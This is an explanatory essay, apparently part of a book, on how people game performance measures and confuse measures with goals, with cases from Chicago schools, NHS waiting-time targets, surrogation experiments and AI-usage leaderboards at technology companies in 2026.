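The average citywide gain was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. Classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their reading gain within weeks, while classes with normal answers kept theirs. The classrooms with ordinary gains but suspicious answers were perhaps the worst for the children, because cheating had made very weak progress look normal.

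Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon stopped promoting children in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes well below average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not increase in average and stronger classes, which were unlikely to be penalised under either policy. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes.

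Jacob and Levitt left out a more common practice. In many classrooms, nearly every child's test ended with a long run of the same letter, which suggests that the teacher had filled in the blanks or told the children how to. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in blanks could only raise scores. Telling children to do this is coaching, as in Kenya, while doing it for them is falsifying the answer sheet, but both produce the same scores.

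Someone who secretly corrects an answer sheet knows that it is supposed to show what the child can do. Surrogation is an unlikely explanation too, because that person can see that the child got the question wrong. A teacher who cheated out of kindness, to save a child from repeating a year, would probably have started with the weakest children. But in an earlier version of their study, Jacob and Levitt found that cheating most often benefited children between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally. Moving those children above the national norm was the easiest way to keep a school off probation.

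## English hospitals and ambulances under waiting-time targets

Jacob and Levitt detected altered answer sheets in Chicago by looking for patterns that rarely occur without cheating. Inspectors of English ambulance services found a similar pattern in response times in the early 2000s, when managers could lose their jobs for missing a target. Hospitals also gamed their targets, but patients waited much less than before, and later research suggests that one of the targets saved lives.

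### Targets and star ratings

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides care through local organisations called trusts, which run hospitals or ambulance services. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of Category A calls, the immediately life-threatening emergencies, within eight minutes. Hospitals had four hours to admit, transfer or send home patients who came to their accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The share of patients for whom they had to meet this limit rose each year and reached 98 per cent at the end of 2004.

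Ambulances had been expected to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts met this target for only 40 per cent of these calls. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing annual star ratings, which condensed about 50 targets into one score for each organisation. A poor score embarrassed managers publicly and put their jobs at risk. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

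Reported performance improved quickly. The eight-minute target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst ambulance trust met it for nearly 70 per cent of calls. The share of A&E patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, even though more people used A&E.

### A spike at eight minutes

Much of the data came from the trusts themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. When a regulator, the Commission for Health Improvement, examined ambulance trusts, it found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. Bevan and Hood show that corrected records have a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that someone changed times just over the limit to just under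 it.

Economists call such a pile-up *bunching*. Distances and traffic vary gradually, so they should not cause a sudden change in the number of calls at eight minutes. Suppose the rest of a trust's records suggest that 50 calls should fall in the minute before the limit and 45 in the minute after, but the trust reports 80 and 15. There are 30 more calls than expected before the limit and 30 fewer after it, so about 30 calls have probably shifted from the later minute to the earlier one.

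A spike in recorded times just within the target doesn't show how staff met it. They may have changed the times or sped up responses that were about to miss the limit. An ambulance crew has little control over the last minute of a journey, so a tall, narrow spike at eight minutes looks suspicious. A&E staff track waiting times and decide when a patient leaves, so they could produce a spike at four hours simply by attending to whoever is closest to the limit.

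Careless record-keeping can also produce a spike at the time limit, because people who estimate times favour round numbers and limits are often round. But a clerk who rounds to the nearest five minutes will produce spikes at both five and ten minutes, whether or not there is a target.

Changing recorded times between eight and nine minutes can add only the calls that fell in that minute, so it probably doesn't explain most of a rise from 40 per cent to nearly 70. Trusts also had other ways to raise the figure. Some classed fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls as Category A and others more than half, and they did not all start the clock at the same moment. The classification rules sometimes gave less serious cases priority over patients in urgent need. Bevan and Hood also report strong allegations that some trusts moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. That would get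 help to more people within eight minutes, but rural patients would wait longer.

### Four hours in A&E

Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring their A&E performance. Patients who came to A&E during that period may well have got faster care, but those who came a month later did not benefit, and patients whose operations were cancelled were worse off.

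Some hospitals left patients outside in ambulances until A&E staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls while they waited. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for anyone they admitted as an emergency. Some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

Officially, 96 per cent of A&E patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported this. Patients may misjudge a long wait, but they would have to do so often to explain the gap of 19 percentage points.

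The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from a waiting-time target for new appointments with eye specialists. A major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. This is a severe case of the multitask problem, and it could have happened without anyone falsifying a record.

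Bevan and Hood sort health-service providers by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise nor disguise them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, an ambulance controller who changes a recorded response time from 8 minutes 40 seconds to 7 minutes 55 seconds may care about patients but think the 45 seconds made no difference to this one. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and hide what they do. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how many people belong to each group.

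It is less clear what the government wanted. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious observer could conclude from the lack of audits that ministers did not want to find gaming, because finding it would have undermined the reported successes. If so, managers who adjusted their figures were giving their superiors what they wanted, as in the cases that Kerr attributes to hypocrisy.

### Looking for harm across the country

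Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested the four-hour target for harmful side effects using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They looked for *effort substitution*, in which staff neglect unmeasured work, and for gaming, which they define as making measured performance look better than it is. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any side effect critics had predicted.

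Kelman and Friedman's findings conflict with Bevan and Hood's account less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood took their examples from surveys, inspections and inquiries, some of which uncovered gaming by chance. Such examples show that a practice occurred but seldom how common it was. A study of every trust is better at showing whether the harm was large enough to matter nationally, but it can miss practices that are rare or do not show up in the data. The two pairs also define gaming differently. Bevan and Hood include bringing in extra staff for the measurement period, whereas Kelman and Friedman's definition arguably excludes it, because waits during that period really were shorter.

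*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares changes in planned treatment in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that the two countries have in common. England cut the maximum wait for planned treatment in stages from 18 months to six. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime.

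Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment, without discharging them sooner or taking fewer emergencies. Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell, by 0.33 percentage points against an average of 1.7 per cent. However, deaths among emergency heart-attack patients fell too. A target for planned treatment is unlikely to explain that, so something else in England may have lowered both death rates. The evidence that the target shortened waits is stronger, because English hospitals that were closer to missing it admitted more patients.

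Those hospitals also took more people off their waiting lists. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in a quarter, removed 14 more from its list and suspended 8 more, which stopped the count of their waiting time. A hospital can have good reasons to remove or suspend patients, such as when they are too ill for surgery. Propper and colleagues conclude that the practice either reflected better management or was too rare to affect overall results. But they acknowledge that some of the people removed may never have had hospital treatment, and their data would not show what happened to them.

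Waits for planned treatment did not bunch just below the limit. The government lowered the limit every year, so a patient who had waited almost as long as this year's limit allowed would soon exceed next year's. Hospitals could therefore manipulate their waiting lists without causing waits to bunch there.

### How the four-hour limit affected deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in A&E waits at four hours in the records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target was for 95 per cent of patients to wait no more than four hours. A hospital that missed it in any week of 2011–12 paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, more than twice the average amount it received for treating a patient. The researchers had no comparison country and no systematic records from before the target, so they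 used the spike to estimate the target's effects.

They assumed that the target had not affected waits below three hours or above 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to those waits to estimate what the waits in between would have been without it. They chose 400 minutes because, with that cutoff, the shortfall of patients after four hours matched the surplus before. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients between three hours and 400 minutes, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the four-hour limit to before it.

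The method would fail if staff had slowed down quick cases to rush the slow ones. Gruber and colleagues checked for this and found that hospitals prioritized patients in much the same order in busy and quiet periods.

Estimating the effect on deaths took another step, because the target had changed which patients left in the hour before the limit. Let p be the share of them who would have left in that hour anyway, and m₁ their death rate. Let m₂ be the death rate to expect among the others, who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If leaving sooner made no difference to anyone's health, the death rate for the whole group would be

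p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂

Suppose that p is 70 per cent, m₁ is 2.5 per cent and m₂ is 4 per cent. The expected death rate is then 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.95 per cent. If only 2.55 per cent of the group die, the target has lowered the rate by 0.4 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues' actual estimate was also about 0.4 points, a 14 per cent reduction in deaths within 30 days. The percentage reduction in deaths within a year was smaller, at 3.1 per cent, mainly because many more patients die in a year than in a month. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, calculates from these estimates that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

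The estimate depends on the assumption that staff did not consider patients' health when choosing whom to hurry. If they hurried the healthier ones, the formula would overstate the expected death rate, and so the number of lives the target saved. To check, the researchers applied the same formula to patients' ages, which no target can change, and it predicted them correctly. It also correctly predicted the risk of death they had calculated from age, sex, medical history and arrival by ambulance. But these facts explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in deaths, and a doctor can see much more at the bedside. The researchers reply that doctors had little choice, since typically only three or four patients were near the limit at once and about as many doctors were on shift.

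Falsified times explain little of this spike. The final digits of invented times tend to be unevenly distributed, and by that test staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and they would have avoided a fine if staff had changed a few more records.

Some of what doctors did to meet the limit still looks like gaming. The share of patients leaving in the last hour who were admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, yet the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or time on the ward. Many of these admissions seem to have served mainly to end the recorded wait, and they raised the government's payments for ward care by about 5 per cent. The extra admissions probably don't explain the fall in deaths, which was largest for the diagnoses in which waits had fallen most and no larger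 on days when the target led to more admissions.

Bunching at a limit is therefore weak evidence that staff have abandoned the goal behind it. A doctor who turns to a patient after three hours and fifty minutes can both help the patient and meet the target. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who complained that staff referred to patients by how long they had been there, which sounds like surrogation. They also quote a nurse who remembered people lying on trolleys for 12 hours before the targets. Both accounts could be fair descriptions of the same department. The estimate covers hospitals about a decade after the star ratings began, so it can't show how much of the earlier improvement was real, and it doesn't apply to ambulances.

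New Zealand had a similar experience with a six-hour limit. In at least four health districts, hospitals moved patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or stopped the clock before patients had left. The Health Research Council of New Zealand nonetheless reports that researchers associated the limit with hundreds fewer deaths. This is weaker evidence than Gruber and colleagues' estimate, since other changes in care could have contributed.

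England's four-hour standard outlasted the star ratings, but hospitals stopped meeting it. In January 2024, The Spectator's *We don't need targets to know the NHS is failing* (2024) cited a BBC analysis that found the standard was last met in July 2015. In June 2024, Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reported that the NHS in England was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets. It called for fewer targets, based on how much care the NHS can provide. More than eight years of missed targets suggest that hospitals could not, or would not, close a large gap by changing the figures.

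## Experiments on managers who take the measure for the goal

Waiting-time records can't show whether A&E staff had come to see meeting the four-hour limit as their goal or only wanted to avoid a fine. In an experiment, a researcher can tell all participants what the goal is, pay some of them on a measure of it, then stop paying and see what they do.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term surrogation for what happens when managers forget that measures only represent a firm's strategy and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". The word goes back to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who in 1975 called anything that conveys the state of something else a surrogate.

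Suppose a company wants its IT help desk to solve problems quickly and reliably, and rates each technician by the number of requests, or tickets, he closes in a shift. In an example from Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, technicians sometimes pick the easy tickets and leave hard ones waiting for weeks. A technician who is gaming the count knows this is bad service. He would deny that resetting twelve passwords does more for the company than restoring the payroll system, and he would take on harder tickets if the count stopped mattering.

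A technician who surrogates, or takes the measure for the goal, might go on choosing password resets after the company had stopped counting. He could probably still recite the help desk's official goal, but he doesn't use it when he decides what to do or judges how well he has done.

Some researchers use "surrogation" more loosely. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, suggests that managers may surrogate consciously because they care only about their metrics. One of Akinyele's examples is a lecturer who gives higher grades near the end of the semester to get better student evaluations. But a lecturer who does this on purpose knows that good evaluations are different from good teaching, so she is gaming the evaluations rather than surrogating.

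### Answering an easier question

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation with *attribute substitution*, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. A person may answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. This can happen when what she has to judge is hard to assess, something related comes readily to mind, and she doesn't catch and reject the switch.

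Performance measures meet the first two conditions almost by design. A hotel chain surveys its guests because it can't observe their satisfaction directly, and it sends out the scores so that managers will think about them. A manager who wonders whether her guests are happier than last year can easily end up checking whether the score is higher instead.

Paying her for the score should make it even more prominent. Choi and colleagues therefore predicted that surrogation would be more common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategic goal than among those paid on several. One reason to expect this is that several measures can move in different directions. If the survey score rises but fewer guests return, the manager can't infer the guests' satisfaction from either figure and has to think about the guests again.

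Two experiments supported both predictions. Participants tended to make the choice that maximised the measure, even when that choice worked against the strategy. The tendency persisted when Choi and colleagues removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure had a cost. Gaming for pay could explain the first result but not the other two, because someone who cared only about money would have had no reason to favour the measure in either case.

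### A bonus at the water plant

Without a check of this kind, researchers can easily mistake gaming for surrogation. In Akinyele's study, 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. The aim was to cut costs by changing the chemicals the plant used, and a consultant had suggested nine alternatives. All nine kept the number of microorganisms within the acceptable range but could still lower the quality of the water, which might seriously affect people who were very old, very young or in poor health.

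Half of the participants earned a fixed sum worth $5, whichever alternative they chose. The others earned 20 per cent of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency. Akinyele scored the choices from 1 to 9, with a higher number meaning more surrogation. The average score was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions.

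However, the bonus was a share of the savings, so a participant could have understood that the plant existed to supply safe water and still have chosen larger savings to earn a bigger bonus. The multitask model predicts the same result even when participants understand the goal.

Akinyele also varied what the city council wanted. Some participants read that it was rigid and tried to maximise savings whatever the consultant warned, as long as the water met the standards. Others read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. The first group agreed much more strongly that the council was rigid (6.35 against 2.58 on average), so the participants had understood the description. Yet the difference between the groups' choices, 6.03 against 5.58, could easily be chance. With 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of a whole point. Still, their own pay seems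 to have influenced these participants more than the council's wishes did, as we would expect if they were gaming the measure.

### Chess players who stopped having a boss

In 2019, the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley published a better test, which Strategic Finance describes in detail. It uses two ways to judge who is winning a game of chess. The *material count* compares the pieces each side has left and ignores where they stand. The *engine score*, which a chess program calculates, also accounts for position and is a better guide to who will win.

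Bentley showed experienced chess players ten boards at a time, each with its material count. For each board, the players bet on whether white or black would win and wrote a few sentences explaining why. In some games one side was far ahead because it had more pieces, and in others because its pieces were better placed. One game with an advantage in pieces had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4, while one with an advantage in placement had an engine score of 4.36 and a material count of 0.

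An experienced player should bet about the same on both games. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a strategic one. A player can be biased without ignoring position completely. If he gives half the proper weight to everything except material, he will value the first advantage at 4 + 0.34/2 = 4.17 and the second at only 4.36/2 = 2.18.

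The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss, and then for themselves again. In the middle phase, the boss evaluated four players at once and divided a bonus among them. He saw the material counts and the bets, but not the boards, the engine scores or who had won. Some players knew he would also read their explanations, and the rest knew he would not.

Players who could not explain themselves to the boss became more biased when he judged them. This was probably sensible, since a large bet on a side with no extra pieces would look foolish to someone who saw only the count. In the last phase, no boss judged them and the best bets earned the most, but their bias did not return to its earlier level. Players whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before.

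Tiredness doesn't explain the result, because both groups studied the same number of boards and wrote the same number of explanations. The players also probably weren't trying to please the researcher in the last phase, because a biased bet could cost them money.

Bentley's explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A player who has just bet against his own judgement to satisfy a boss can reduce the discomfort by deciding that material matters more than he used to think. If Bentley is right, people who game a measure can come to believe in it. The effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency, as we would expect if dissonance were the cause.

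The players' goal, however, was still to win their bets, and an experienced player would surely have agreed that position matters. They changed how much weight they gave to one piece of evidence about who would win, and they may have done so without changing their minds about chess. After ten boards on which material was what counted, a player might keep looking at the pieces first out of habit. The experiment doesn't show whether he would still have done so a week later.

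### Measures that carry no pay

People can fixate on a number even when they get no reward for it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who treats her daily step count as the measure of her health and neglects her diet and posture.

Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams tested whether managers also surrogate, meaning that they treat a measure as if it were the goal. They reported in *Surrogation*, a working paper, that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers do this, without any pay attached. It happened even when the researchers told participants that the measure was no more important for their pay than the others. This looks like the attention-directing effect that accounting researchers have found in bonuses for workers, except that no bonus is involved.

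Managers who take the measure for the goal could also be making a reasonable guess about what the firm wants. Measuring things costs money, so a manager who learns that her firm has chosen to track one aspect of its strategy may infer that this aspect matters most. She may infer this even if she is told that the measure has no special influence on her pay. A participant in an experiment might likewise assume that the researchers would not have mentioned a measure unless they expected her to use it.

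The working paper also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. For a later study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains while they read phrases describing either measures or strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to measures than to strategies, and regions that respond less to concrete words showed the reverse. Participants with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less.

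The first of these findings fits attribute substitution, which requires the measure to come to mind more easily than the goal. But it may reflect little more than wording, since "survey score" is a more concrete phrase than "customer satisfaction". It also doesn't show that anyone confused the two, because the brain responded to them differently. The link with response times is more useful, because people who take longer should avoid surrogation more often if it is a shortcut, but there would be no obvious reason for them to do better if people firmly believed that the measure was the goal. Still, careful people may both take longer and surrogate less, so the correlation doesn't prove that slowing down a hasty manager would help.

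### Whether a reminder is enough

The evidence suggests that correcting the shortcut of taking the measure for the goal often requires more than mentioning the goal just before the manager decides, even though a shortcut ought to be easy to correct.

In Bentley's experiment, all players had to write down a reason for every bet, even those whose boss would not read the reasons. Writing gave these players a chance to notice that they were neglecting position, but they became biased anyway. Letting the boss see the explanations prevented the bias, probably because players no longer had to make bets that looked good on the material count alone. The players already knew what made a good bet, and the remedy seems to have worked by changing what they could expect from the boss.

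A follow-up by Choi and colleagues, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), found that managers surrogated less when they took part in selecting the strategy. Deliberating without making the choice did not seem to help. People who deliberate about a strategy have to think about what it is for, so deliberation should have reduced surrogation if a lack of information were the cause. Perhaps choosing a strategy makes people feel responsible for it. Deliberation may still help a little, though, because an experiment can miss a small effect.

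Managers may also be less prone to surrogation when mistakes have worse consequences. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, compared more and less flexible performance measurement systems for investments in new products. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. In those conditions, a manager has more reason to ask whether last year's measure still reflects the strategy, and a flexible system may give her permission to act on the answer. If so, some managers under rigid systems may have seen the problem but assumed they had to follow the measure anyway.

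These results fit the idea that people use the measure as a shortcut better than the idea that their beliefs about it change lastingly, at least for measures they have only just met. Bentley's experiment is the best evidence that acting on a measure can alter judgement, but the change was in how players read a chess position. A direct test would give half of the participants a one-sentence reminder of the goal before each decision, and ask all of them afterwards how closely they thought the measure tracked the goal. If the reminder restored good decisions, the participants had been using a shortcut. If they believed the measure was nearly perfect, they would keep following it despite the reminder, and their answers would reveal that belief.

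### Remedies in companies

Michael Harris and William Tayler used the research to advise managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019. According to CustomerThink's *The Power and Peril of Performance Metrics*, they recommend that managers make sure employees understand the strategy, involve as many of them as possible in formulating it, avoid linking pay to metrics, and use several metrics.

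The first recommendation is hard to apply in a large firm because the benefit in the 2013 experiment came from selecting the strategy. A bank with thousands of branch staff can consult all of them but can't let each of them choose. Using several metrics is easier, but it may reduce surrogation without reducing gaming. The clerks at Kerr's insurance company, for example, had two measures and still overpaid claims.

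Narrative reports can help with both problems. At the IT help desk, technicians began sending short daily accounts of their work, in which they could explain that a hard ticket had kept them from closing many others. Strategic Finance reports that they no longer felt they had to concentrate on the easy tickets, though it gives no figures. The reports take time to write and read, and a firm that can't spare the time all year might use them only when it introduces a new measure. They also depend on a supervisor who can tell a hard problem from a good excuse, since technicians who have learned to game the ticket count might learn to game the reports too.

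Some executives want their managers to surrogate. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers at firms that use dashboards, which are screens showing a few key measures. They found that executives designed the dashboards to make operational managers concentrate on those measures. Managers who thought the measures matched the strategy also thought that they and their firms performed better. These are the managers' own opinions, and people who have taken a measure for the goal can be expected to report favourably on it. But if the executive has chosen the measures well, a manager who follows them without thinking about the strategy may be doing what the executive wants, and saving time.

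Managers can also work with measures every day without mistaking them for the goal. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* (2026) describes two case studies of medical-device makers whose managers tried to reconcile competing demands for low cost, high quality and good service while keeping sight of the higher-level goals behind the measures. The article argues that company values, rituals and stories influence how managers interpret a number. Two case studies can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the laboratory finding that surrogation is less likely when there are several measures.

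Harris and Tayler's main example of surrogation is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it measured this by *cross-selling*, which means selling more products to existing customers. Harris and Tayler argue that management came to treat cross-selling as the strategy, which led to a scandal over accounts that staff opened without customers' permission. Surrogation is a poor explanation of why employees opened these accounts, because they could hardly have believed that they were building relationships by opening accounts their customers didn't know about. It better explains why an executive who saw the cross-selling figures rise would conclude that relationships with customers were improving.

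## Employees ranked by their use of AI tools in 2026

By early 2026, several large technology companies had leaderboards that ranked employees by how much they used AI tools. A high rank usually earned a joke title or a badge, and none of the leaderboards described in press reports came with a set bonus. Employees gamed them anyway, and some told reporters how.

### Counting tokens

AI language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so a prompt of a sentence or two takes about 30 tokens. A student who writes and revises an essay with a chatbot might use 10,000. AI *agents*, which can work on software unsupervised for hours, use far more. In Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*, the AI entrepreneur Ege Erdil estimates that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week.

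AI companies charge by the token, so employers already had a figure for how much each person used the tools. They wanted one because many software developers were reluctant to use AI. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI output "a little" or "not at all". A token count shows whether a developer has tried the tools, but a useful answer and a useless one can take the same number of tokens. Using as many tokens as possible became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

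### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

The best-known leaderboard was "Claudeonomics", which a Meta employee created on the company's internal network and named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, revealed the leaderboard in April 2026.

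Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, or about 700 million each. Erdil's single agent would use that many in a week. The top user's 281 billion tokens would have required more than 90 such agents running all month. Munis calculates that this user's tokens could have cost Meta $1.4 million at $5 per million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the cost for the whole company at $900 million. His figure implies a price per token three times as high as the one Munis used, and he thinks Meta probably got a large discount.

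These volumes don't show how much of the use was wasteful. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said the people at the top of the board produced throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. Employees could view one another's prompts, so the gaming was fairly open.

Meta told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January it introduced a review system with bonuses of 200 per cent or more for the best performers. Impact is different from token use, but Deccan Herald reported in March that managers had started to consider AI use in performance reviews. The Information also reported that Meta had a separate, official dashboard of software engineers' token use. Engineers could reasonably suspect that their token use would affect their reviews.

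The leaderboard closed two days after the news broke. According to a message posted there, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company, but Gergely writes that Meta removed it, perhaps because of the waste.

One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra use all along, because records of it could help train the company's next coding model. If so, employees running pointless agents were giving Meta what it wanted, as in the cases Kerr attributes to hypocrisy. But if one employee built the board independently, it is only weak evidence of Meta's aims.

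### Amazon's KiroRank

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that heavy users earned badges called PhoneTool awards.

Amazon also had a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. Staff used an in-house tool called MeshClaw to set agents to work on unnecessary tasks, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. One employee spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools.

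Amazon reportedly told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews. But several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Roytburg's *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026). In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, some employees admit to cheating, and one of them did so after management said they weren't using AI enough.

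Amazon had shut KiroRank down by early June. The company announced internally that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, and remarks by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, partly supported their suspicion. He reportedly told staff that the tool's creators had "good intentions" but that it had led to extra costs, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Both explanations could be true, since a ranking can persuade people to try a tool and also lead them to use it wastefully.

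An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that employees had created KiroRank and that it had closed. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* quotes the spokesperson as saying that it "was not a formal or approved tool". The evidence of cheating, and of what employees believed about their reviews, comes from unnamed sources.

### Gaming without a bonus

Employees might try to raise their rank for status or because they fear that a low rank will harm them. These motives should lead to different behaviour. Gaining status from Claudeonomics meant reaching the top 250, or 0.3 per cent of the workforce, so most employees had no realistic chance. Employees who fear a low rank only have to avoid standing out as low users.

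Gergely's interviews at two other companies suggest that fear motivated engineers to use AI tools. Microsoft had its own leaderboard, and a fairly new software engineer there was worried about job security. The engineer did not care about reaching the top but didn't want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their own spending beside a minimum expected amount, which one week was $100 on one tool and $70 on another. They could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If enough people do this, the average keeps rising and they have to spend more to stay above it.

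In the multitask model, an agent responds to the reward he expects, even if nobody has promised it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her manager looks at token counts, and that a low count would then cost her $20,000 in bonuses. Keeping her count low costs her $1,000 on average. Raising it takes her almost no effort, because an AI agent does the work, and her employer pays the bill. Even a faint suspicion therefore makes gaming worthwhile, and management would have to remove nearly all doubt to stop it. Amazon's employees had reason to doubt its reported assurance about reviews, because there was also a target for weekly use and at least one manager had complained about too little use.

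The engineers who described their methods clearly knew that they were wasting money. The Microsoft engineer asked AI questions that the documentation answered faster, and had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use. The engineer also gave agents tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand, and watched them fail. Surrogation can't explain this, because the engineer did not mistake token use for useful work.

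It is less clear whether employees knew what their companies did want. In *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026), David Martin of Boston Consulting Group says that senior leaders are struggling to explain their AI strategy, which makes it harder for employees to understand the objectives. In his firm's survey of nearly 12,000 workers, 66 per cent said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time AI saved them. An engineer can know that a pointless prompt doesn't help the company without knowing what good use of AI would look like.

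These accounts come from a small number of people who chose to speak to reporters. Nobody has published an estimate of how many employees gamed these rankings or what share of the tokens they wasted.

### A company that counted pull requests

Better data come from a mid-sized software company that set a target for output rather than AI use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year by adopting AI. The company measured productivity as the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which normally goes through review before being merged.

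*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
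| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer more than doubled. The researchers describe the merge rate as about flat, although it fell by six percentage points. In a separate analysis, they found that a developer's own merge rate did not drop when she adopted AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also held steady.

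Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so the researchers compared developers who adopted it with colleagues in the same month. In their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output of pull requests by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of adoption of only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

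Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. A manager who judged progress by token spending would have greatly overestimated it.

Pull requests got larger, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Output did not jump when the company announced the target. Each developer's output began to rise when she started using AI, and doubled over about nine months. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers take these results as evidence against gaming, but acknowledge that the results don't show what the added code was worth.

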